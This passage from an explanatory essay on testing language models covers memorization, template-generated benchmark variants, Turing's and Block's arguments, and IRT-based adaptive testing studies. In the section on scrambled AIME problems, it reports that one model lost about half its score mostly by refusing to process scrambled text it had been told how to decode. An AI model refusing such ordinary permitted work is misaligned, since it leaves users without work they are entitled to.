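Ul Haq and Cabot conclude that both models understand software testing well but that small changes can still mislead them. The evidence for both conclusions is weaker than it looks. They altered only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so some errors would have appeared even if they had repeated the questions unchanged, and they did not run that comparison. The evidence of understanding is also weak, because most of the changes (synonyms, extra sentences and reordered options) keep the content of the correct option, and a model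 that has memorized it can still pick it out. Only the "none of the above" version removes the correct option, and GPT-5 failed about 14% of those questions, far more than with any other change.

### Generating questions from templates

Writing variants by hand is slow, but a template can turn one question into thousands. A template for the snail puzzle would leave the depth *D*, the daily climb *u* and the nightly slip *d* blank, and calculate the answer by a formula:

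day of escape = (D − u) / (u − d), rounded up to a whole number, + 1

The template would also need constraints, such as *d* < *u* < *D*, for the formula to make sense. But these constraints exclude the snail that slips back as far as it climbs, so the template would never produce this variant, the most revealing one, unless its writer had thought of it separately.

The best-known project of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). It took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school maths word problems, and used templates to generate 50 variants of each. According to *LPDS* (2026), each template contains a problem's variables, constraints and step-by-step solution, with blanks for the names and numbers. The 25 models tested did worse on the variants, which the paper took as a sign that language models don't really reason. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) later found that newer models also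 lost accuracy on GSM-Symbolic.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment with 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. With just 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach significance, so the other 12 may still have done worse on the variants. A more damaging finding is that the numbers in the variants tend to be larger than those in the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. Once they allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant in 4 of the 8 models. Only two models had results for which they found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data. All 20 models are small and old by now, but the problem would affect a test of any model.

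Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, kept the new numbers small to avoid this. Three newer open models still lost between 12 and 26 points on altered GSM8K problems, though much less on two sets of simpler problems. But here too, the altered problems came from ones a model had already solved. Software also generated and checked the altered problems with little human involvement, so faulty questions may account for part of the loss.

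Another way to avoid harder arithmetic is to scramble the text and leave the mathematics unchanged. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, did this to problems from AIME, an American maths competition, for example by reversing the order of the words, and told the models how to decode them. Averaged over 13 kinds of scrambling, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while two open models lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text, which has nothing to do with mathematics or memory. The small losses of the other two leading models don't rule out memorization, because a model that has decoded the text has the original problem and can recall the answer.

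Changing a problem's conditions seems to reveal more than changing its wording. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 variants of the 100 problems used in GSM-Symbolic and gave them to four older models. The stronger models performed well on variants with paraphrases, typing errors and odd formatting. But when a problem rested on an impossible premise, all four tended to calculate an answer without flagging the premise.

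Templates also lose their value if developers train on them. GSM-Symbolic is now available as a ready-made task in a public software library, and *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026), a paper on training methods, uses that version. A model trained on thousands of problems from a template may have learned the template, even though each new problem is one it hasn't seen. Its score would then show little about how well it solves problems of any other form.

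### Secret and regularly replaced questions

New, unpublished questions avoid many of these difficulties. GSM1k is a set of school maths problems that people wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models did clearly worse on it than on GSM8K, which suggested that they had partly memorized GSM8K, but the scores of the leading models of the time dropped little. LiveBench, which also began in 2024, takes questions from recent sources such as maths competitions and news articles, and regularly replaces old questions.

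Test questions are hard to keep secret because an evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's computers to test a commercial model. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from a leak, but the new ones may be easier or harder, so scores from different years may not be comparable.

Secret tests can also saturate. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks were highly saturated, meaning that they could no longer reliably tell the best models apart. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so the comparison is weak. Benchmarks made from templates did not differ significantly from the rest. A test can also saturate without contamination, because models have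 mastered its subject. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, regular updates and rotating hidden subsets.

### Linked questions about one concept

A fresh question can still miss a candidate who handles one kind of task well but fails at another, as the potemkin experiment showed with definitions. Linked sets address this by testing the same concept with several kinds of task and scoring the answers together. For refraction, the tasks might be to predict a ray's path through a flat sheet of glass and through a prism, find the mistake in a diagram, and design a piece of glass that bends light in a given direction.

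Scoring whole sets makes luck less important. A candidate who guesses has a 1 in 2 chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, but only a 1 in 16 chance of getting four in a row. Linked questions can also reveal a mistake when the tester doesn't know the right answer. If a candidate says that one ray bends more than another, and later says the opposite, at least one answer is wrong. Consistent answers prove less, because a candidate with a firm misconception can also be consistent. Malek and colleagues' puzzles work as linked sets too, because the evidence of memorization comes from the pattern of results across the familiar puzzle, its trivial version and the version in a new setting.

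The tester still has to think of every question in advance, which is harder when testing models than when testing students because models' mistakes are less familiar. An examiner can follow up a strange answer, but a fixed set includes a follow-up question only if its writer predicted that answer.

### What adaptive questioning has to beat

A fair trial of adaptive questioning compares it with fresh fixed questions on the same topics, equal in number and written with equal care. Suppose that a model scores 90% on an old public test, 74% on a new fixed test of the same material, and 70% when an adaptive examiner questions it. The new fixed test exposes 16 of the 20 points of apparent false understanding without adapting to the model. A study that compared the examiner only with the old test would wrongly credit all 20 points to adaptive questioning. The same problem applies to AI interviewers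 that rewrite benchmark questions as they go.

Comparing raw scores from the two methods can mislead, because an examiner may ask harder questions than those on the fixed test. A better measure is how well each method predicts the candidate's performance on further tasks that neither method used. Researchers could also record an examiner's questions to one candidate and give them, as a fixed list, to other candidates of similar ability. If the list predicts their later performance as well as live questioning does, adapting the questions to each candidate did not improve the prediction.

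## What can a questioner learn that a list of questions cannot?

The best-known argument for live questioning comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1950) proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. A year earlier, Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of feeling and know that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners already use a viva voce, or oral examination, to find out whether a person understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

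Turing imagined an oral examination about a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator points out that Mr Pickwick reminds people of Christmas, which is a winter's day. The candidate answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

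Anyone who had read the sonnet could have written the opening question beforehand, but the later questions depend on the candidate's answers. After the candidate rejects "spring" because of the metre, the interrogator offers a word that fits, and the candidate has to find another reason. The candidate then objects that winter is unpleasant, so the interrogator offers a pleasant winter's day. A prepared list could include these follow-ups only if its writer had foreseen the answers. If each question had three likely answers, and each answer needed its own follow-up, the writer of a four-question exam would have to prepare 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 questions.

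### A machine with every answer in storage

Turing thought that nobody would call a machine an "easy contrivance" if it could keep up such answers. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a contrivance that could, the machine mentioned earlier that looks up its replies in a vast table. Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

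Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. For consistency, they write the replies that his Aunt Bertha might give. When the examiner types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the examiner types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C. It handles follow-up questions as easily as opening ones because it stores whole conversations rather than separate answers. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence in its replies comes from the programmers.

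Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His chess is brilliant, but we learn nothing about him from it. An examiner faces the same problem when a candidate has a hidden helper, and better questions won't solve it.

The obvious objection is that the table would be too large to build. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ different twenty-word sentences make sense and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument is about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only needs to be logically possible. *Behaviorism and psychologism* criticises *Psychologism and Behaviorism* even on that ground, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.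 But the size of the table matters a great deal to a tester, who wants to know about candidates that exist.

### Why the table cannot exist

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) calculated how long a conversation must be before no physical object could store all its possible versions. He used the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which a verifier asks partly random questions and becomes convinced of a claim with a small, calculable chance of error.

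Shieber begins by showing that a sample of answers can establish a general capacity. Suppose that a candidate has the capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible lines of questioning. The examiner draws *k* of them at random and passes the candidate if it responds sensibly to more than 75%. The chance that a candidate without the capacity passes is then less than

e^(−k/16)

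This is about 1 in 500 for 100 draws, 1 in 140 million for 300, and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. (Shieber gives 1 in 10¹⁰ for 300, which does not follow from the formula.)

A candidate that passes by lookup must therefore have stored replies for a large share of all possible conversations, including those the examiner never tried. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2ⁿ possible conversations of *n* characters. Shieber assumes that storage can hold one bit in every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale below which physicists think space has no usable detail. This gives 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could have affected us occupies less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which Shieber rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. Since 2⁶⁷⁰ is larger than 10²⁰⁰, the table would not fit in the universe once conversations reached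 670 characters, which is about 140 words or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would not fit for conversations of 800 words, or about four minutes of speech.

This calculation rules out the complete table, but it does less to rule out ordinary memorization, because it assumes that the examiner may ask about anything. An exam on light passing through flat glass has far fewer possible questions, and a candidate might have stored good answers to most of them. Block also suggested a hybrid with a modest stock of stored conversations and a bag of tricks, which might do as well as ordinary people, who get bored and misread things. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, not to have shown that whoever passes is intelligent.

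Shieber adds that such a proof convinces only the examiner. A reader of the transcript cannot tell whether the examiner chose the questions freely or kept to topics the machine handles well, as happens in a "cooked demo". A published interview with an AI model is therefore weaker evidence for its readers than for the interviewer.

The proof also doesn't depend on adaptation. Shieber's examiner chooses each line of questioning at random, regardless of how the candidate did on the others, so a secret list chosen at random in advance would expose the lookup table just as well. Shieber adds in a footnote that a judge who bases new tests on the candidate's earlier behaviour could in theory make errors much rarer still.

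### Can the candidate dodge the question?

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, agreed with Turing that behaviour in typed English is a good basis for a test, but they thought free conversation makes trickery too easy. ELIZA, a simple program from 1966, convinced some people that they were talking to a psychiatrist, partly because a psychiatrist can get by with encouraging the patient to go on. In the Loebner competition, a restricted version of Turing's test, judges had five minutes with each candidate, and the programs filled the time with puns, quotations and emotional outbursts instead of clear answers. An interrogator can repeat a question that a program has evaded, but that takes time, and two people may still interpret the same transcript differently.

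As an alternative, Levesque and colleagues proposed a set of short questions with two possible answers. An interviewee in IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* said that with multiple choice "you can't trick your way out of it". In one question, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because it's too big, and the candidate has to say which of the two is too big. Changing "big" to "small" reverses the answer but nothing else in the sentence, so the candidate can't rely on word order. The writers also have to avoid sentences that a candidate could solve by association. If some women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, a candidate can tell who "they" are without understanding the sentence, because pills can't be pregnant. The tester keeps the collection hidden, picks one version from each pair at random, and needs no expert to mark the answers. Levesque and colleagues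 suggested 50 questions, and someone who guesses has about 1 chance in 475 million of getting 45 or more right.

Language models now handle such sentences easily, but the point about evasion still holds. It applies to free-form answers, whether or not the questions adapt. An examiner can choose every question based on the previous answers and still insist on one of two options, and an essay paper that is the same for everyone still lets candidates evade the question. But when answers are restricted, a candidate who picks the right option for a bad reason gets full marks, and nobody could hold Turing's examination about the sonnet in this form.

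A candidate also cannot predict Levesque and colleagues' questions, although the tester wrote all of them in advance. A test can therefore be unpredictable without being adaptive, and the calculations below show what each property contributes.

### Catching a candidate who has memorized most of the answers

Suppose that a candidate has memorized the answers to 90% of all the questions that could come up and fails the rest. An examiner draws 20 at random. The chance that the candidate has memorized all 20 is

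0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

So the test catches this candidate 88% of the time without adapting its questions. With 29 questions, the candidate's chance of a perfect score falls below 5%.

The calculation assumes that the examiner draws each question independently from the whole range and that the candidate never guesses correctly. If the candidate can guess from four options, the chance of getting all 20 right rises to about 0.21. Requiring a perfect score is also harsh, because a candidate who understands everything but slips on 5% of questions would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. One mistake in 20 therefore shows very little about whether a candidate has memorized the answers, and telling a 90% memorizer from a slightly careless expert takes a much longer test.

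If the examiner looks only at whether answers are right or wrong, adapting the questions can't reveal the first failure any sooner than a fixed list could. As long as every answer is right, the examiner's rule for choosing questions produces the same sequence for every candidate. Someone could write that sequence down beforehand, and the candidate would fail at the same question. Adapting the questions helps only if the examiner uses the content of right answers, as Turing's interrogator does, or chooses later questions in response to a wrong answer.

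### Finding a limit

Suppose that there are 1,000 levels of difficulty, and that the candidate passes every level up to some limit and fails every level above it. The examiner wants to find the limit and knows only that the candidate can pass level 1. The examiner starts with a question from level 501. If the candidate passes, the limit is between 501 and 1,000, so the next question comes from level 751; otherwise it comes from level 251. Each answer halves the range, and because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten questions are always enough. A fixed list needs 999 questions, one for each level from 2 to 1,000, to be sure of finding the exact limit.

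This procedure is called bisection, and *Approximation of Functions* (2026) gives it as an example of an adaptive method that is enormously faster than any non-adaptive one. The advantage is smaller if an approximate answer is enough. Ten evenly spaced fixed questions narrow the limit to a range of about 91 levels, and bisection needs four questions to do at least as well.

The weak assumption is that answers never mislead. If each answer has a 5% chance of being misleading, one early error can send the search into the wrong half, and the chance that all ten answers are reliable is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Asking three different questions at each level and going by the majority raises that chance to about 93%. This takes 30 questions, still far fewer than 999. Computerized adaptive tests handle misleading answers more efficiently by estimating probabilities.

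A worse problem arises if the levels are not in order of difficulty for the candidate. The models that solved the hard chameleon puzzle and then failed its trivial version had no single limit on a scale from easy to hard. Halving would still produce a number for them, but it would mean little.

### Telling a gap from a slip

A candidate gets a question about prisms wrong. It may have been a careless slip, or the candidate may not understand prisms. Suppose that slips cause failure on 5% of questions, and that a candidate with a real gap fails 80% of the questions about it. Each failure is then 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 times as likely if there is a gap. If the examiner asks three more questions about prisms and the candidate fails them all, they favour a gap by

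16³ = 4,096 to 1

The questioner has to combine this ratio with how common gaps are. If only 1 topic in 100 hides a gap, the odds before any question are 99 to 1 against a gap. After the original failure, a slip is still about six times as likely as a gap. After three more failures, a gap is about 660 times as likely as a slip. Each right answer multiplies the odds in favor of a slip by nearly five.

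The multiplication is valid only if nothing links the failures except the gap itself. If all four questions use a term that the candidate misread, or the examiner has the wrong answer in mind, the three further failures add little to what the first one showed. An examiner can reduce this risk by varying the wording and the kind of task. The rates of 5% and 80% are also invented for the example, and experiments are needed to find out how often a model's failures really recur.

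A fixed test that asks four questions on each of 50 topics has 200 questions. If an examiner instead asks one question per topic and three more after each failure, a candidate with gaps in five topics will fail about six opening questions on average, four because of gaps and two because of slips, and the exam will take about 69 questions. But the examiner will typically miss one of the five gaps, because a candidate with a gap still has a 20% chance of getting the opening question right. The fixed test would miss a gap altogether only if the candidate got all four questions right, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 600.

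### Why an average is different

A benchmark score is usually an average, and adaptation helps much less in estimating one. If the questions come in no useful order, the answer to one doesn't help the questioner choose the next. *A Sample of Samplers* (Goldreich) surveys methods of estimating the average of a huge set of values to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong. These methods need to look up a number of values proportional to (1/ε²) × log(1/δ). *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average* (Canetti, Even and Goldreich, 1994) proves that general sampling methods cannot improve on this by more than a constant factor. In practice, about 385 random questions are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Halving the error to 2.5 points takes about 1,540.

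Mathematicians have also proved that adaptation gains nothing in a large class of problems where there is structure to exploit. Let *f* describe how far a candidate's performance on each question departs from what the tester expected, and suppose that asking a question reveals this departure exactly. The tester wants the average departure. The theorem makes two assumptions about which candidates are possible. If *f* is possible, so is its mirror image −*f* (symmetry), and if *f* and *g* are possible, so is any blend of the two (convexity). The proof then goes as follows:

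1. Let the adaptive examiner question a candidate whose answers are all exactly as expected, so that every reading is 0, and write down the questions.
2. Among the possible candidates who give 0 on all of these questions, let *h* be the one with the largest average, *r*. Its mirror image −*h* also gives 0 on all of them and has the average −*r*. The examiner asks both the same questions, gets the same answers and makes the same estimate, so the estimate is wrong by at least *r* for one of them.
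3. Now give the same questions to everyone as a fixed list. If *f* and *g* produce identical readings, then (*f* − *g*)/2 is also a possible candidate and gives 0 on every question, so its average is at most *r*. The averages of *f* and *g* therefore differ by at most 2*r*, and an estimate midway between the extremes is never wrong by more than *r*.

So in the worst case, the fixed list is as good as the adaptive examiner it came from. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) states the general result that the questions chosen for the zero case can be used for every case. Adaptation can help a little when the target is more complicated than a single number. *On the power of adaption and randomization* (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, 2024) puts the gain at a factor of two at most if the method makes no random choices.

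Real scores don't fit the symmetry assumption, since a candidate expected to get 95% can score far more than 5 points below that but at most 5 above it. *Adaptive approximation of monotone functions* (Gaillard, Gerchinovitz and de Montbrun, 2023) reviews a more realistic case, in which the curve only moves in one direction, as a success rate does if it never rises with difficulty. Here too, evenly spaced fixed questions estimate the average as well as any adaptive method that makes no random choices. Adapting the questions helps only when combined with random choices, and the number of questions needed for an error ε then grows as ε^(−2/3) instead of ε^(−1). For an error of 0.001, that means around 100 questions instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors. These results assume that the tester can observe the exact success rate at each difficulty, whereas a single real answer is only right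 or wrong.

The halving calculation is consistent with all this because it assumes that each candidate has a sharp limit. A candidate who passes every level up to 700 and none above it has an average of 70%, and halving finds that in ten questions. An equal blend of that candidate and one whose limit is 300 would pass everything up to 300, half of the questions from 301 to 700, and nothing above. If such candidates are possible, finding the point where performance drops is no longer enough to determine the average. Mathematically, the candidates with sharp limits do not form a convex set, and *Adaptive Approximation for Multivariate Linear Problems with Inputs Lying in a Cone* (2019) points out that adaptive methods may do better when the set is not convex.

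According to the same paper, one practical reason people like adaptive methods, even where they are provably no better, is that the user doesn't have to decide in advance how much measurement will be enough. But a tester can also work through a fixed list in order and stop once the result is clear. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) separates the benefit of stopping early from the benefit of choosing the next question. It finds that stopping early helps in every case it covers, while choosing the next question adds a further gain only in some. An experiment that lets the examiner stop early should therefore also let a tester using the fixed list stop early.

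## How does computerized adaptive testing choose the next question, and what does it gain?

Computerized adaptive testing (CAT) is the most thoroughly studied way to automate adaptive questioning. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the candidate's ability and picks the stored question that should improve the estimate most. Like the halving procedure, it uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, but it allows for slips and lucky guesses.

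*Adaptive Testing*, a review article, traces the practice of choosing questions based on earlier answers back to the intelligence tests that Alfred Binet devised in the early twentieth century. Binet's examiners questioned children one at a time and moved to easier or harder questions depending on how the child was doing. This was impractical for large groups. It also made people hard to compare, because 8 out of 10 on easy questions may show less ability than 5 out of 10 on hard ones.

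The American psychologist Frederic Lord developed much of the solution, item response theory (IRT), from the 1950s on. David Weiss and others used it to build computerized tests. *Improving measurement quality and efficiency with adaptive theory* (Weiss, 1982) reports that adaptive tests were shorter than conventional ones and classified people more accurately in simulations, and that trials with real test-takers supported this. Nursing and medical licensing exams now use computerized adaptive testing.

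### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

IRT puts candidates and questions on the same scale. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for a candidate's ability. By convention, 0 is the average of some reference group and 1 is its standard deviation, so most candidates in that group fall between −2 and 2. Each question has a difficulty *b* on this scale and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. In the two-parameter model, the chance *P* of a right answer is

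P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. For a candidate one unit above that, the chance is 73% if *a* is 1 and 88% if *a* is 2. If *a* is close to 0, strong and weak candidates do about equally well, which often means the question is badly written or its answer key is wrong.

On a multiple-choice test, even a very weak candidate sometimes guesses correctly. The three-parameter model allows for this with a minimum chance of success, *c*:

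P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a question with four options, *c* might be about 0.25. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* that when a language model takes the test, *c* may reflect memorized answers or a tendency to favour certain options, as well as guessing.

Testers estimate *a*, *b* and *c* by calibration, which means giving the questions to many candidates and fitting the model to the pattern of right and wrong answers. The calibrated questions form the item bank, and the program treats their values as known when it tests a new candidate. CAT therefore can't use a newly written question until testers have calibrated it.

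### How much can one answer reveal?

A question reveals little about candidates who are almost certain to get it right, or almost certain to get it wrong. IRT expresses this as item information, which in the two-parameter model is

I = a²P(1 − P)

The factor P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the candidate has an even chance. Suppose that the program's current estimate is θ = 0 and that the bank contains these three questions:

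| Discrimination *a* | Difficulty *b* | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2% | 0.07 |

The program asks the question with an information value of 1.00. The question with a difficulty of 2 discriminates just as sharply, but only among much stronger candidates.

Information adds up from question to question, and the standard error (SE) of the ability estimate is roughly

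SE = 1 / √(total information)

For a standard error of 0.25, the total information must reach 16. That takes 16 questions with an information of 1.00, 64 with an information of 0.25, or 227 of the very hard ones. Guessing raises these numbers. In the three-parameter model, information is the squared slope of the curve for *P*, divided by P(1 − P). If *c* is 0.25, the best question's information falls from 1.00 to 0.60, and the candidate needs 27 such questions instead of 16.

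### The testing loop

A typical program works as follows:

1. Start with a provisional estimate, usually θ = 0.
2. Calculate the information of every unused question at the current estimate.
3. Ask the question with the most information. (Some programs pick at random from the top few, so that the same questions don't come up all the time.)
4. Mark the answer as right or wrong and update the estimate.
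5. Recalculate the standard error. Stop if it is small enough or if the test has reached its maximum length. Otherwise return to step 2.

A common way to update the estimate starts with a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that shows how likely each ability is before the test. After a right answer, the program multiplies the curve's height at each ability θ by the chance that a candidate of that ability would answer correctly. After a wrong answer, it multiplies by the chance of answering incorrectly. The mean of the new curve is the new estimate.

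Suppose the candidate correctly answers the question with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. The estimate rises from 0 to 0.61, and the standard deviation of the curve shrinks from 1 to 0.80. A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to −0.61. Either answer changes how much information each remaining question provides. The table includes two more questions, one fairly hard and one fairly easy.

| *a* | *b* | Information at the start | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
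|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.52 |

Because the candidate answered correctly, the next question is the fairly hard one. A wrong answer would have led to the fairly easy one. If the candidate gets the fairly hard question wrong, the estimate drops back to 0.32 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.69. Each answer moves the estimate less as evidence builds up.

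An equation shows how the program can compare candidates who answered different questions. Let *u* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the two-parameter model, the ability that best explains the answers alone, ignoring the starting curve, is the θ for which

a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … = a₁P₁(θ) + a₂P₂(θ) + …

The left side is the candidate's score, with each question weighted by its discrimination. The right side is the score expected of someone with ability θ on the same questions. A candidate who is given harder questions needs fewer right answers to get the same ability estimate.

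Among candidates who answer the same questions, the ability estimate depends only on the weighted total of correct answers, so if the questions are equally discriminating, it doesn't matter which ones a candidate got right. A model that solves the hard chameleon puzzle and fails its trivial version then gets the same estimate as one that does the reverse. A tester interested in understanding can check separately for such odd patterns, but the ability score doesn't show them.

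### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this method to follow language models through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers test saved copies of a model during this stage to see whether it is improving. Hofmann and colleagues tested 467 saved copies of six models on six public benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, in which a model must choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They calibrated the questions on the published results of 102 other models, leaving out any model related to the six.

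They judged the method partly by how well a model's score on one benchmark predicted its rank on a second benchmark for the same ability. They call this validity and measure it by how many places the prediction was off. They also measured how much scores fluctuated during training, by dividing the sum of all the rises and falls by the net change from start to finish. A score that rises steadily gets a value of about 1.

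Adaptive tests differ from ordinary ones in both scoring and choice of questions, so Hofmann and colleagues also tested a version that used IRT scores but picked questions at random. These are the results with 100 questions per benchmark:

| Choice of questions | Scoring | Error in predicted rank (places) | Ups and downs relative to net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Share correct | 16.9 | 19.8 |
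| Random | IRT ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive | IRT ability | 8.7 | 6.1 |

The prediction improved by 8.2 places, and IRT scoring accounts for 6.3 of them. Adaptive selection accounts for most of the drop in noise. With 10 questions, it cut the error from 14.1 to 10.1 places, but with 500 it made almost no difference (8.4 against 8.3).

The measure of noise divides by the net change, so it becomes very large when a model barely improves on a benchmark. With random questions and ordinary scoring, it was 49.7 on MMLU but 3.8 on HellaSwag, so a few difficult benchmarks dominate the average. The adaptive method still had the lowest value on all six benchmarks, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the average.

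Hofmann and colleagues also compared their method with fixed sets of questions that other researchers had selected using IRT. One of these, metabench, averages 143 questions per benchmark. It predicted ranks about as well as an adaptive test of the same length (with errors of 8.7 and 8.6 places, respectively), but its scores were over three times as noisy. A good fixed test can therefore match an adaptive one in validity, if validity means only how well the test predicts ranks.

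Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions. In 100 MMLU questions, random selection included an average of 0.75 with a wrong answer key, compared with 0.01 for adaptive selection. Faulty questions tend to have low discrimination, and the information a question provides depends on the square of its discrimination, so the program rarely picks them. A tester could get much the same benefit by removing questions with low discrimination from a fixed test.

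Finally, the number of questions needed for the same precision varied. One model needed about 20 questions on HellaSwag early in training and over 80 midway through. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, treats choosing the next question and deciding when to stop as separate problems. A test with randomly chosen questions can also stop early.

### ATLAS

Li and colleagues built ATLAS, an adaptive test for finished models. Using results from a public leaderboard of open models, they calibrated each of five benchmarks on about 3,500 to 4,700 models, then tried the adaptive test on several hundred others. The strictest version stops when the standard error falls to 0.1, but never before 30 questions.

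Li and colleagues compared each test model's adaptive estimate with its estimate from the whole bank. On HellaSwag, ATLAS used an average of 41 of the 5,600 questions, and its estimates differed from the full-bank ones by an average of 0.157 on the ability scale. With 100 random questions, the average error was 0.240. Li and colleagues also converted the estimates into a predicted percentage of right answers on the whole bank. The table gives both kinds of error.

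| Benchmark | Questions asked by ATLAS | Ability error: ATLAS | Ability error: 100 random questions | Percentage error: ATLAS | Percentage error: 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 points | 2.6 points |
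| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |

ATLAS is more useful for placing a model on an ability scale than for predicting its average score. In estimating ability, it beat random selection on four benchmarks and tied on GSM8K, with fewer questions each time. In predicting the percentage of right answers, it did slightly better than 100 random questions on two benchmarks and worse on three, again with fewer questions. The weaker results for percentages are consistent with the mathematical finding that adapting the questions gains little when estimating an average.

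The error of 0.157 on HellaSwag is also about twice what one would expect from a standard error of 0.1. Most of the excess seems to arise because Li and colleagues used different formulas for the adaptive and full-bank estimates. When they used the same formula for both, the error fell to 0.087.

They also report that 23% to 31% of models moved more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of by the share of right answers. Both rankings used the whole bank, so this result is unrelated to adaptive testing. Ten places is also a small move in a list of more than 3,000 models. The two kinds of score were closely correlated, at 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag.

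Better evidence that the ability scores do more than reorder the models comes from comparing two benchmarks. Model rankings on GSM8K agreed more closely with those on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions when both used ability (a rank correlation of 0.74) than when both used the share correct (0.50). As in Fluid Benchmarking, the improvement comes from how the answers are scored, and a tester can score a fixed test the same way.

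### Medicine, free-form answers and safety

*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models with an unpublished bank of 2,815 questions from a Chinese medical exam. The bank was calibrated on answers from more than 40,000 medical students rather than from models. The adaptive test asked an average of 37 questions, 1.3% of the bank, and its estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank.

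Random selection alone achieves most of that saving. In a simulation with the same bank, Zheng and colleagues found that an adaptive test needed an average of 58 questions to reach a given precision, while a random selection needed 89. Random selection therefore saves about 97% of the questions, and adaptation raises this to 98%. Adaptation is still worthwhile, because it shortens the random test by about a third.

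They also report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank, and credit this to clear gaps between the models. But several neighbouring models differ by 0.01 or less on the full bank, while the adaptive estimates have standard errors of about 0.3. Errors that large should have made some neighbours swap places, so the perfect match is hard to believe.

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extended CAT to tasks such as translation and summarization, where answers are scored from 0 to 1 instead of marked right or wrong. With 2% of the questions, the adaptive method's rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.75 with those from the full tests. The correlation was 0.62 for the same number of random questions and 0.71 for a fixed set of highly informative questions. The fixed set did best on four of the nine measures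 and the adaptive method on another four.

The method stops testing a pair of models when confidence that one is better reaches 95%, and otherwise reports a tie. Of the pairs it ranked, 99% were in the correct order, but it reported ties for about half of all pairs, while the full tests left only about a quarter undecided.

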